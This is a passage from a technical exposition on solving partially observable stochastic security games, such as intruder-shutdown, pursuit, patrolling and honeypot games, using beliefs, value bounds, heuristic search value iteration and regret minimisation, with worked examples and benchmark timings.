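Suppose first that the defender knows the entry rate and responds as well as possible. Starting from the 0.10 belief, the results are:

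| Entry rate | Belief after an alert | Best response to an alert | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | Carry on | −0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | Carry on | −0.28 |
| 0.206 | 0.67 | Either | −0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | Shut down | −0.18 |

The attacker does the most damage at a rate of about 0.206. At lower rates it misses opportunities, and at higher rates the alerts become so informative that the defender acts on them.

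At the equilibrium rate, an alert leaves the defender indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, so the defender's belief alone does not determine what to do. The equilibrium probability of shutting down is the one that makes the attacker indifferent between entering and staying out. If the defender shuts down with probability q after an alert and never after a quiet night, the defender's expected payoff is q − 1 if the attacker enters and −0.4q if the attacker stays out. These are equal at q = 5/7, where both are −2/7, or about −0.29. An intruder who was already inside does the same damage as one who enters.

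The defender's expected payoff is therefore −0.29 whatever the true entry rate is. The belief of 2/3 is correct only if the attacker plays the equilibrium strategy, but the guarantee holds even if the belief is wrong.

A defender might instead assume an entry rate of 0.20, calculate a belief of 0.66 and take the action that looks better. Since 0.66 is just below 2/3, this defender carries on after every alert. An attacker who works this out will enter every time, and the defender's payoff falls to −1.

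In a game with many stages, the attacker also has to consider how each action will affect the defender's later beliefs. The belief is still easy to update. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005) note in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* that the belief at any stage depends on the attacker's strategy only at earlier stages, so once that strategy is fixed, the players can calculate the beliefs in order.

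In some games, the defender can avoid relying on a belief about the state. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) studies games with a fixed number of stages in which the defender sees the attacker's actions but not the state, and only the attacker's actions influence how the state changes. The defender keeps a list of numbers called the regret, with one number for each state, based on the payoff the defender's strategy can guarantee if that is the true state. The defender can play optimally using only the regret and the stage number, and can update the regret without knowing the attacker's strategy.

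### Why one belief is enough

In many games with hidden information, each side has to consider what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. One-sided games avoid these beliefs about beliefs. The attacker knows every action the defender has taken and every signal the defender has received, so it can calculate the defender's belief. The defender does not need a separate model of the attacker's beliefs, because the attacker knows the true state.

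After an alert in the example, both sides therefore know that the defender's belief is 2/3. Both can plan from this belief, as they planned from the state in Shapley's games. This assumes that both use the equilibrium strategies to calculate the belief. If the defender assumes a different entry rate, the attacker may misjudge the defender's belief, but the defender keeps its guarantee if it still plays the maximin strategy.

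The belief only has to cover what the defender does not know. In Horák and Bošanský's pursuit games, the pursuer knows where its own units are, so the game's value depends on their positions and on a belief about the evader's position.

### Why the value is convex

To compute the value for every belief, it helps to know what shape it has. Fix any strategy for the defender. The attacker sees the starting state before acting, so for each starting state s it can choose the response that is worst for the defender. Call the resulting payoff α(s). This number does not depend on the defender's belief, which only says how likely each starting state is. The strategy therefore guarantees

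Σ β(s) α(s),

which is a linear function of the belief. With two states, its graph is a straight line.

In the shutdown game, three defences matter:

| Defence | Guaranteed payoff if the attacker starts outside | Guaranteed payoff if the attacker starts inside | Best if the initial belief in an intruder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down after 5 alerts in 7 | −0.29 | −0.29 | below 0.29 |
| Shut down after every alert | −0.40 | 0 | 0.29 to 0.78 |
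| Always shut down | −4 | 1 | above 0.78 |

The defender can choose whichever defence is best for the current belief, so the optimal value at each belief is given by the highest of the three lines. The maximum of any set of linear functions is convex, so its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

Convexity also means that free information cannot hurt the defender on average. At an initial belief of 0.5, the shutdown game is worth −0.2. If a perfect test first showed both sides whether an intruder was inside, the value would be −0.29 or 1 with equal probability, averaging about 0.36.

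The proof works only if the attacker sees the state. Otherwise, the attacker has to choose one response for all the states it considers possible, so what a fixed defence guarantees is no longer linear in the belief. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) finds a form of convexity in games where neither side sees everything, but it applies to more complicated objects than beliefs about the state, except in special cases such as one-sided games.

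### The Bellman equation

Let y be the defender's odds over its actions in the current stage and x the attacker's odds in each state. The value of a one-sided game satisfies

V(β) = max over y of ( min over x of [ R(β, y, x) + γ Σ Pr(a, o) V(β′) ] ).

R is the expected payoff in the current stage. The sum runs over the defender's possible actions a and signals o, Pr(a, o) is the probability of each combination, and β′ is the resulting belief. This is the Bellman equation for the game, and the expression in square brackets is the payoff of the stage game at belief β.

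In Shapley's tables, each pair of actions has a fixed payoff, and the odds only determine how often each pair comes up. In this stage game, the attacker's odds also determine the next belief. If the attacker often takes an action in one state and rarely in another, the defender learns a lot about the state from any signal the action causes. Minimising over x accounts for both effects, which is how the equation handles the circularity between beliefs and strategies. In the shutdown game, minimising over the entry rate gives the rate of 0.206.

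Convexity ensures that swapping the maximum and minimum doesn't change the result, so each stage game has a value. As with Shapley's operator, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any convex initial guess for V gives a sequence that converges to the equation's only solution.

If the guess for V is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, a linear program solves the stage game at any given belief, and the next guess is again a maximum of finitely many linear functions. But the number of functions can grow very quickly. Even in a POMDP with two actions and two signals, the simplest exact method turns one linear function into 2, then 8, 128 and 32,768 over four rounds. Practical algorithms therefore approximate the value from above and below and focus on the most relevant beliefs.

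### Should the defender assume that the attacker sees everything?

Horák and Bošanský acknowledge that few attackers see everything, but point out that the pursuer typically does not know what the evader has learned. Horák and colleagues similarly argue that a network's defender cannot safely assume that anything is secret, because an intruder may have broken into the system or have inside information.

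The resulting defence also holds against less informed attackers, since an attacker who sees everything can always ignore some of it. But the defender may prepare for an attacker who knows more than any real one. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of 25 years of research in that field, warns that worst-case defences may be too complicated and significantly degrade a system's performance.

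A game studied by Hörner and colleagues helps show how large the loss can be. In a security version, one of two machines has an exploitable flaw each night. The intruder attacks one machine while the defender guards one. If the intruder attacks the flawed machine while the defender guards the other, the attack succeeds and the defender loses 1. The defender sees which machine the intruder attacked, but not which machine had the flaw or whether the attack succeeded. From one night to the next, the flaw stays on the same machine with probability p and otherwise switches to the other.

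For p between 1/2 and 2/3, Hörner and colleagues prove that an intruder who always sees the flaw can inflict an average loss of p/(4p − 1) per night. The table compares this with an intruder who never learns where the flaw is, assuming that it is equally likely to start on either machine:

| Chance that the flaw stays on the same machine | Average loss to an intruder who sees the flaw | Average loss to an intruder who does not |
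|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Seeing the flaw doubles the damage in the first row and makes no difference in the last. If the flaw moves at random every night, the intruder can attack it openly, because tonight's attack doesn't reveal where the flaw will be tomorrow. If the flaw never moves, attacking it more often than the other machine would reveal its location, so the intruder's best strategy is to choose targets as if it didn't know where the flaw was.

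When p = 2/3, the intruder uses its knowledge part of the time. Suppose the defender thinks machine 1 has the flaw with probability 2/3, and it does. The intruder attacks machine 1 half the time and otherwise attacks machine 2, which gains it nothing that night. After an attack on machine 2, the defender thinks the flaw is equally likely to be on either machine.

Preparing for an intruder who sees the flaw can lead to a worse defence against one who does not. When p = 2/3, the optimal defence that Hörner and colleagues describe guards the machine that the intruder attacked last with probability 0.8, which limits the average loss to 0.40. But an intruder who knows nothing about the flaw can also inflict a loss of 0.40 by alternating between the machines. A defender who tosses a coin every night to choose which machine to guard loses an average of 0.25 to this intruder and 0.50 to one who sees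 the flaw. The coin is therefore better on average if the defender is more than 40 per cent sure that the intruder cannot see the flaw.

When p = 1/2, every defence loses 0.50 per night to an intruder who sees the flaw, so the worst case gives a defender no reason to prefer one over another. Against an intruder who cannot see the flaw, always guarding the same machine also loses 0.50, while choosing the machine by coin toss loses 0.25, so a sensible defender would toss the coin.

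Whether the attacker's knowledge changes the best defense also depends on the layout of the network. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares attackers who know exactly where the defender has placed its sensors, attackers who are uncertain, and attackers who know nothing about the placement. For the MiR100, a mobile robot that moves goods around inside buildings, the best placement and the attacker's chance of success were the same in all three cases. Most routes to the robot's critical parts pass through a few bottlenecks, so the defender should watch those whatever the attacker knows. In Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with many alternative routes, the best placement depended on what the attacker knew.

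Their comparison concerns the attacker's knowledge of the defender's current action, which an attacker in a one-sided game does not have. It also rules out random placement, which can make that knowledge much more valuable. In one example, the attacker can take either of two short routes, which work with probability 0.80 if unguarded, or a long one that works with probability 0.35. The defender can guard one of four nodes. An attacker who sees the placement succeeds with probability 0.80, compared with 0.60 for one who thinks the guard is equally likely to be at any node. But if the defender tosses a coin to decide which short route to guard, an attacker who knows about the coin but not how it landed succeeds with probability at most 0.40.

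The assumption does the most harm when the defence depends on deception. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) includes another example, taken from earlier work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, in which an attacker who knows the state can avoid a trap. Suppose that one of two machines has a working sensor, and that the defender can check one machine's log each night. The defender gains 1 if the attacker chooses the machine with the working sensor and the defender checks that machine's log. If neither side knows which sensor works and both are equally likely, the game is worth 1/4 per night to the defender. An attacker who knows can always choose the other machine, which reduces the value to 0. A defender who assumed that the attacker knew which sensor worked would therefore see no benefit in installing it.

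A modeller can study decoys and hidden sensors by reversing the roles. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) considers a defender who has complete information and an attacker who may have only part of it. This game also has a value, which the players can find using a belief based on the information they share. Such a model can show what a decoy is worth, but its guarantee fails if an insider tells the attacker which machines are decoys.

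## Computing the defender's strategy from upper and lower bounds

Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires too many linear functions to be practical except in tiny one-sided games. Heuristic search value iteration instead keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true value, and narrows the gap between them only where this affects the answer for the initial belief. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons developed the method for POMDPs in 2004, and *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) extended it to one-sided games.

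### The starting bounds

Any fixed defender strategy guarantees a payoff linear in the belief, which gives a lower bound. The algorithm starts with the uniform strategy, which chooses every action with equal probability at every stage. The attacker faces a Markov decision process against a fixed strategy, so ordinary value iteration finds the guaranteed payoff for each state.

For the upper bound, the algorithm solves an easier game in which the defender sees everything. Shapley's method gives the value of this game in each state, and the defender cannot do better with less information. These values are upper bounds at the beliefs where the defender is certain of the state. For other beliefs, the algorithm interpolates linearly between the known points, which still gives an upper bound because the true value is convex.

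In the shutdown game, the defender starts with a belief of 0.10 that an intruder is inside the network and decides after one night whether to shut it down. A defender who decides by tossing a coin gets 0 on average if an intruder is inside by morning and −2 if not, so an attacker who starts outside stays there. This gives a lower bound of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. A defender who could see whether an intruder was inside would shut the network down only if there was one, for a payoff of 1, and would otherwise get 0. The upper bound is therefore 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and the true value is −0.29.

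### One trial

The algorithm improves the bounds by simulating play from the initial belief. Each simulation, or trial, works like this:

1. At the current belief, solve the stage game twice, once with the lower bound as the value of future play and once with the upper bound.
2. Add a linear function to the lower bound and a point to the upper bound.
3. For each action the defender might take and each signal that might follow, calculate the next belief and the gap between the bounds there.
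4. Move to the next belief whose gap most exceeds a set tolerance, after multiplying each excess by the probability of reaching that belief. Repeat from step 1.
5. When no next belief exceeds the tolerance, go back through the visited beliefs in reverse order and update the bounds at each one again.

The trials stop when the gap at the initial belief is at most ε, the precision that the modeller has asked for.

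A linear program solves each stage game. For the lower bound, it chooses the defender's odds y(a) and a guarantee V(s) for every state so as to maximise Σ β(s) V(s), subject to

V(s) ≤ Σ y(a) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(o, s′ | s, a, b) α_{a,o}(s′)

for every state s and attacker action b. The first sum runs over the defender's actions a, and the second over a, the signals o and the next states s′. Each α_{a,o} is y(a) times a mixture of the linear functions found so far, and represents how the defender will continue after taking action a and seeing signal o. The resulting V is the guarantee of an actual strategy, so the algorithm can add it to the lower bound. The program for the upper bound returns a single number, which becomes a new point above the current belief.

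In steps 3 and 4, the defender's odds come from the upper-bound game and the attacker's from the lower-bound game. Each side is therefore as optimistic as the bounds allow, which leads the simulation towards beliefs where the bounds differ.

For the shutdown game, three trials are enough:

| | Belief visited after the night | Lower bound at the start | Upper bound at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
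| Before any trial | | −1.80 | 0.10 |
| Trial 1 | 0.06, after a quiet night | −0.43 | −0.01 |
| Trial 2 | 0.67, after a quiet night | −0.43 | −0.29 |
| Trial 3 | 0.95, after an alert | −0.29 | −0.29 |

In the first trial, the attacker stays out because it expects the defender to toss a coin. A quiet night then has probability 0.86, so the algorithm explores that case first and finds that the defender should carry on. Once the defender has this option, the attacker in the lower-bound game enters about three times in four, so the second trial reaches a belief of 2/3. Shutting down and carrying on are equally good at that belief. The table assumes that the linear program picks carrying on, so the lower bound doesn't improve until the third trial adds shutting down.

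### Why the trials end

The tolerance grows with the number of stages because discounting makes later errors matter less. An error of ε/γ in the next stage is equivalent to an error of ε now. With a target gap of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and payoffs spanning a range of 100, the tolerance would exceed any possible gap after about 90 stages, so every trial would end.

The algorithm could still run infinitely many trials, because the attacker can change its odds slightly and lead the defender to a belief very close to one the algorithm has already finished with. Horák and colleagues therefore tighten the tolerance slightly, so that finishing with one belief also finishes with every belief within a small distance of it. Only finitely many beliefs can all be more than that distance from one another, so the algorithm must eventually stop. This could take an extremely long time, because with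 the numbers above the distance has to be less than 0.001.

### From bounds to strategies

In a POMDP, a player can look up the best action for the current belief, but this can fail in a game. In the shutdown game, the defender should shut down with probability 5/7 after an alert, and it cannot determine that probability from its belief of 2/3 alone.

The defender therefore also needs to keep a list of floors, one for each state. A state's floor is the payoff that the rest of the strategy must guarantee if that state is the true one. The first list is the linear function with the highest value at the initial belief. At each stage the defender solves the lower-bound program again, now requiring that no V(s) falls below its floor. The solution gives the odds for this stage and a new list of floors for each action and signal.

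In the shutdown game, both floors start at −0.29. After an alert, they become −2.86 if there is no intruder and 0.43 if there is one. Shutting down with probability q gives the defender an expected payoff of −4q without an intruder and 2q − 1 with one, so only q = 5/7 meets both floors. The floors hold whatever the attacker does, even if the defender's belief is wrong.

The attacker can work out the defender's belief and play the solution of the upper-bound game at that belief, without needing lower bounds. This keeps the defender's payoff at or below the upper bound.

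If the lower and upper bounds at the initial belief are l and u, the defender's strategy guarantees the defender at least l, and the attacker's strategy limits the defender to at most u. Neither side can gain more than u − l by switching strategies, so the two strategies form an ε-equilibrium once this gap is at most ε. The defender can stop the calculation early and still have a strategy that guarantees the current lower bound.

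### Tests on pursuit, search and patrolling

The same research group later tested an improved version on three kinds of security game. They scaled the payoffs to a range of 100 and stopped when the gap reached 1.

In the pursuit game, the defender controls two pursuers who start in the top left corner of a three-row grid, and the evader starts in the bottom right. At each stage everyone moves to a neighbouring cell, and the defender gets 100 when a pursuer enters the evader's cell. Discounting makes an early capture worth more. The pursuers know their own positions but not the evader's.

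In the search game, an intruder tries to cross a graph and reach a target, and the defender loses 100 if it succeeds. The defender's units patrol two checkpoint zones, and each unit stays in its own zone. The intruder leaves a trace at every node it enters, which the defender may find later, but the intruder can remove the trace by waiting at the node for one move.

In the patrolling game, a patroller moves around a randomly generated graph whose nodes are targets with different values. The attacker watches and decides where and when to strike. The patroller doesn't know whether an attack has begun, and loses the attacked target's value if it doesn't reach that target within a set number of steps.

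| Game | States | Time to reach a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit, 3 × 7 grid | between 1,299 and 3,171 | 10,267 seconds |
| Pursuit, 3 × 8 grid | 3,171 | gap still 1.245 after 10 hours |
| Search, zones of width 5, two units in the first zone and one in the second | 4,656 | 560 seconds |
| Search, zones of width 5, one unit in each | 964 | 640 seconds |
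| Patrolling, 17 targets, attack takes 3 steps | at most 856 | 305.5 seconds |
| Patrolling, 17 targets, attack takes 4 steps | at most 856 | 70 per cent of games solved within 10 hours |

The number of states doesn't reliably predict how hard a game is to solve. The larger search game has 121,239 possible transitions and the smaller one only 9,633, but the smaller one took longer because its single unit in the first zone leaves gaps that the unit in the second zone has to cover, which makes the two harder to coordinate. In the patrolling games, one extra step made many games unsolvable in the time allowed, probably because the patroller has to consider more places and times at which an attack could already have begun. The average gap between the bounds in the unsolved games was only 3.77 after 10 hours.

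Solving the linear programs and removing linear functions and points that the bounds no longer needed typically took about 85 per cent of the running time, because the number of functions and points keeps growing. In the patrolling games with four-step attacks, removal alone took over 40 per cent. In the pursuit games, calculating the starting bounds more precisely made the whole algorithm about ten times faster.

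Horák and colleagues had earlier needed 27 minutes for the larger search game and 3.5 hours for the smaller one, though faster computers may explain some of the improvement since then. Their general method was also mostly faster than the reported times of an algorithm designed for patrolling, and it can handle patrols with unreliable alarms.

### Honeypots and shorter beliefs

These games have a few thousand states, but a game that tracks which machines are compromised has 4,096 states with just 12 machines. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) notes that existing algorithms for one-sided games adapt methods for POMDPs, which usually store a probability for every state. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* avoids storing all these probabilities in a game about honeypots.

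An attacker controls the first machine in a network and wants to reach the last. At each stage it picks a route from any machine it already controls, while the defender puts a honeypot on one link. If the attacker runs into the honeypot, it incurs an extra loss and the defender detects it. The attacker keeps the machines it has taken so far and can choose a new route, but the defender can move the honeypot. The defender wants to maximize the attacker's total loss.

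Take three machines, with links from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 3. In the paper's experiments, a link from machine i to machine j costs j − i, or j(j − i) with a honeypot on it. Without honeypots, the direct route and the route through machine 2 both cost 2. With one, the attacker's costs are:

| Honeypot on | Attacker goes through machine 2 | Attacker goes direct |
|---|---|---|
| Link from 1 to 2 | 2 + 2.67 | 2 |
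| Link from 2 to 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Link from 1 to 3 | 2 | 6 |

The 2.67 is the value of the game that remains once the attacker controls machine 2 and the defender has moved the honeypot. The defender should put the honeypot on the link from 1 to 2 with probability 0.6 and on the direct link otherwise, which raises the attacker's expected cost from 2 to 3.6. A honeypot adds more to the cost of the link from 2 to 3, but catching the attacker early is better because the attacker then has to get past a second honeypot.

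In this network, a defender who detects the attacker on the link from 1 to 2 knows exactly which machines the attacker controls. In a larger network, several routes may share a link, and the defender needs a belief about which set of machines the attacker holds. With 17 machines, there are 32,769 states. The compact version stores 17 numbers, each the probability that the attacker controls a particular machine.

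These numbers leave out how the infections are related. If two machines each have a 50 per cent chance of infection, the attacker might always control both or neither, or might always control exactly one. The algorithm therefore lets the attacker choose the full belief that fits the 17 numbers and is worst for the defender. The calculated value is still a lower bound on the true value, but a small gap between the algorithm's bounds no longer proves that the defence is nearly optimal in the original game.

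The loss was small where the researchers could measure it. On 100 random networks of each size from 5 to 10 machines, the compact lower bound was never more than 1 per cent below the original algorithm's upper bound. The original algorithm was competitive on small networks but ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 machines. The compact version needed less than a gigabyte even with 17 machines. Its loss on those larger networks is unknown because the original algorithm can't solve them for comparison.

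### Counting every stage equally

A defender who wants to catch an intruder quickly may want to minimize the total number of stages, without discounting. The original proof then fails, because it relies on errors shrinking by a factor of γ at every stage. A discount factor close to 1 can be used instead, but it makes the computation slow, and a lower one distorts the problem. With a factor of 0.95, for example, a chase that never ends counts as only 20 stages.

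*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (Tomášek, Horák and colleagues, 2021) instead solves a series of games with a time limit. The defender plays freely for k stages and must then choose actions uniformly at random until the goal is reached. The defender could also play this way in the full game, so the result is a lower bound. For an upper bound, the defender sees everything and incurs no cost after stage k. The method increases k until the bounds are close enough. It requires that random play reaches the goal at a finite expected cost, so it doesn't cover games in which an intruder can hide from a random search indefinitely.

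They tested it on pursuit games with three rows, where each move costs 1 and the target gap was one move:

| Method | Seconds for 3 × 3 | Seconds for 3 × 4 | Seconds for 3 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, no discounting | 2 | 54.5 | 607 |
| Original, γ = 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Original, γ = 0.99 | 4 | 133.5 | 1,385.5 |
| Original, γ = 0.999 | 58.5 | 2,032 | 15,259 |

The new method was 25 to 37 times faster than the original with a factor of 0.999. It still couldn't solve the 3 × 6 grid in 10 hours, but it got within 1.47 moves, compared with 4.96 for the original.

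*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends the algorithm to games in which the players may use only certain strategies, by applying the same restrictions in each stage game. The two resulting strategies still form an ε-equilibrium, but here too the worst-case bound becomes very loose when the discount factor is close to 1.

### Seeing the world through a neural network

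The defender's signals may come from a neural network, such as one that classifies camera images. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which positions vary continuously and the less informed player sees only the network's output. There are infinitely many states, so no algorithm can store a number for each.

Yan and colleagues use networks that divide the space of positions into finitely many regions and give the same output for every position in a region. They calculate these regions and split them further where the payoffs or future values differ. Each function in the lower bound then needs only one number per region. They prove that the gap between the bounds can still be made as small as desired, provided the game has a value and its payoffs and movements also fit a division into regions.

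In one example, a pursuer relies on a network to tell which of nine cells it is in. With a less accurate network, the pursuer repeatedly mistook its own location and searched the wrong places, and the evader learned from the solution which corners were safe. In another example, a car uses a network to predict whether a pedestrian, who acts as an adversary, will cross the road. The algorithm found safe driving strategies from many starting points, but in one case the network recognised the pedestrian's intention too late for the algorithm to find a strategy that always avoided a crash.

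Most of the calculations were far from finished after two hours. For one pursuer and a discount factor of 0.7, the bounds were 5.07 and 9.18 after 15 minutes and 5.28 and 6.63 after two hours. The algorithm completed 169 trials in the first 15 minutes but only 95 more in the next 105, because the linear programs had grown. With two pursuers, the bounds were still 14.1 and 39.9. Only the game with the less accurate network finished early, taking three minutes because the pursuer could reach fewer regions. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) builds on these bounds to compute strategies during play instead of preparing a complete strategy in advance.

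## Games in which neither side sees the whole state

Many intruders know less than the one-sided model assumes. An intruder knows that it controls a machine but not whether the defender has noticed. The defender knows which alarms have sounded but not whether an intruder set them off. If the state includes both who controls the machine and whether the defender has noticed, each side sees only part of it.

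### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose the attacker gets into a machine half the time. An alarm, which only the defender hears, sounds with probability 0.8 if there is an intruder and 0.2 if there is not. After an alarm, the defender switches on extra logging, which may slow the intruder's connection. An intruder's connection is slow with probability 0.6 after an alarm and 0.2 otherwise. By morning, the probabilities are:

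| | Attacker outside | Inside, slow connection | Inside, normal connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| No alarm | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

After an alarm, the defender believes there is an intruder with probability 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. An intruder believes that the alarm has sounded with probability 0.24/0.26, or about 0.92, if the connection is slow, and 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67, if it is normal. The defender does not know which of these probabilities the intruder holds, and the intruder does not know whether the defender is weighing the two possibilities or suspects nothing. Game theorists call this endless series of beliefs about the other side's beliefs a belief hierarchy.

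The higher levels can affect what the defender should do. An intruder who is nearly sure of discovery may wipe the machine immediately, while one who feels safer may stay for weeks. If the logging left no trace, the defender's belief after an alarm would still be 0.8, but every intruder would put the chance of an alarm at 0.8, and the defender's best response might be different. A belief about the state therefore no longer captures everything useful in the defender's history.

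*Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026) runs into this problem in practice. Each player's belief has to include the opponent's, so the list of numbers each player tracks grows with every iteration. Signals that both sides see can help. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines a public belief, which is a distribution over the state and the players' private information given what everyone has seen. It assumes that this belief does not depend on the players' strategies, but in the example it does, because an attacker who breaks in more often changes every number in the table.

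### How hard the problem is

Without a short summary of the past, a strategy has to cover every private history, and the number of pure strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. With two actions and two possible private signals per stage, a pure strategy for T stages specifies 2ᵀ − 1 choices, so there are 128 pure strategies for three stages, about 2 billion for five and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten.

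A problem can have many strategies without being hard to solve, and the formal results concern several different problems. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning over a fixed number of stages is NEXP-hard for two or more partners who share a payoff but not their information, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recounts. No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. For two opponents with exactly opposed payoffs, however, a linear program finds the solution in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, although the tree grows exponentially with the number of stages.

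Some questions about endless play are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014) study games between a partially informed player and a fully informed one in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*. The partially informed player wants to satisfy a parity objective, a type of condition on an infinite play that can express, for example, "the defender eventually clears every intrusion". It is undecidable whether the player can do this with probability 1, and also whether it can do so with positive probability. If the player may use only strategies with finite memory, both questions become EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm exists but needs exponential time in the worst case.

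*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a two-player game in which neither player observes anything has a pure-strategy equilibrium. However, the proof does not require opposed payoffs.

A discounted zero-sum game avoids undecidability if an approximate value is enough, because the modeller can cut it off after finitely many stages. With a discount factor of 0.9 and stage payoffs between −1 and 0, the stages after stage 44 change the total payoff by less than 0.1. But a general game with 44 stages is far too large to solve by listing histories.

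### The occupancy state

Each row of the table of alarms and connections gives the defender's belief about the attacker's situation, and each column gives the attacker's belief about the defender's. The rest of the belief hierarchy follows from these. A joint distribution like this one, over the hidden state and both sides' private histories, is called an occupancy state.

Neither player can observe it during play, and calculating it requires both players' strategies. But a planner can calculate it in advance for any pair of strategies, and can therefore solve an equivalent game:

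1. The state of the new game is the occupancy state σ.
2. Each side chooses a decision rule, which gives the odds of each action for every private history that side might have. In the example, the defender needs one set of odds for an alarm and another for a quiet night.
3. The payoff is the expected payoff of the original stage, averaged over the table.
4. The decision rules determine the next occupancy state σ′ exactly, because the table already includes every chance event.

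With y and x now standing for decision rules, the value satisfies

V(σ) = max over y of (min over x of [R(σ, y, x) + γV(σ′)]).

*HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) proves that this equation holds even though the players do not know each other's past decision rules.

A strategy that solves the later part of a game can still be bad for the whole game. In the example with the guard and two targets, suppose the attacker secretly commits to a target on Monday and the defender places the guard on Tuesday. If the attacker chose A with probability 1/4, the defender loses 0.75 on average wherever the guard goes, so a planner who looks only at Tuesday might always guard B. An attacker who expects this chooses A on Monday and gains 3. Delage and colleagues make the same point with matching pennies, in which one player tries to match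 the side of a coin that the other has secretly chosen.

### Bounds on the value

In 2016, Auke Wiggers and colleagues found that if the proportions within each column of the example's table stay fixed, the value of an occupancy state is convex in the column totals, which are the probabilities of the attacker's private histories. This is because the attacker picks its best response separately for each of its private histories, which is also why the value is convex in the defender's belief in a one-sided game. By the same argument with the roles swapped, the value is concave in the row totals if the proportions within each row stay fixed.

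These properties extend a bound only to tables with the same proportions. To cover other tables, Delage and colleagues prove that the value is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the table changes. A bound for one table therefore gives a looser bound for every nearby table. Without discounting, moving 0.01 of probability from one cell to another changes the value by at most 0.01 times the number of remaining stages times the range of stage payoffs. With five stages left and a range of 4, the limit is 0.2.

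Delage and colleagues use these bounds in the same kind of two-bound search that works for one-sided games. They store each bound with a strategy that achieves it, and a linear program mixes the stored strategies. The final mixture is safe for the whole game, so it avoids the mistake of always guarding B. They prove that the search ends after a finite number of trials, but that number can be enormous.

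### Linear programs and regret minimisation

Two older approaches work directly on the game tree, which contains every possible course of play. The first is a linear program in sequence form, which has a variable for each sequence of a player's own actions and signals instead of one for each pure strategy. With two actions and two signals, a player has 349,525 private histories over ten stages, and the program needs about 700,000 of these variables. That is manageable, but the program must also account for pairs of histories, and the tenth stage alone can have 69 billion of them. An occupancy state can have just as many entries, so using one does not by itself prevent this growth.

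The second approach is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which improves both strategies through repeated play:

1. Start with uniform odds at every private history.
2. Go through the tree and calculate how much better or worse each action would have done than the current odds. Weight the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices allow play to get there.
3. Add the result to a running total for each action, called its regret.
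4. In the next round, choose among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to the regret.

In the guard game, the uniform strategies give the defender −1. Always guarding A would have given −0.5, so the defender's regret for not doing so is 0.5, and it guards A in the next round. The attacker also switches to A, which is now guarded, so its regret for not striking B rises. The strategies keep changing, but their averages approach guarding A with probability 3/4 for the defender and striking A with probability 1/4 for the attacker. CFR+, a faster variant, resets negative regrets to zero.

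CFR-based programs have beaten top professionals at poker. Some of them re-solve the rest of the game during play, adding constraints so that the new solution does not reward the opponent for having deviated earlier.

### How the solvers compare

Delage and colleagues tested their search on five small games, none with more than four states. In the tiger games, a tiger is behind one of two doors and the players get unreliable signals about which. Another game has robots collecting rubbish, and another has two senders sharing a channel. The last is matching pennies. Each method had one hour to bring the gap between the two sides' guarantees down to 1 per cent of the largest possible gap:

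| Game | Stages | Two-bound search | Linear program | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 6 | 8 minutes | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Adversarial tiger | 3 | 2 minutes | 1 second | 8 seconds |
| Shared channel | 4 | gap 4.4% | 3 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Recycling robots | 4 | gap 4.9% | 13 seconds | gap 1.5% |
| Recycling robots | 5 | gap 10.7% | no result | no result |
| Competitive tiger | 5 | gap 53.3% | no result | no result |

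The linear program is the obvious choice when the game tree is small enough. When the tree is too large, the search still produces a result, partly because it merges histories that imply the same probabilities, but a gap of 53 per cent makes that result of little use to a defender.

*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) gives each player a planning state that depends only on that player's own decision rules. This state is the set of all occupancy states that the opponent could have brought about, so planning for the worst of them gives a safe strategy. The paper's algorithm, point-based value iteration, improves the value at a sample of points. In adversarial tiger with seven stages, the algorithm's best version found a strategy whose exploitability rounded to 0.00, while CFR+ ran out of memory and the earlier search ran out of time.

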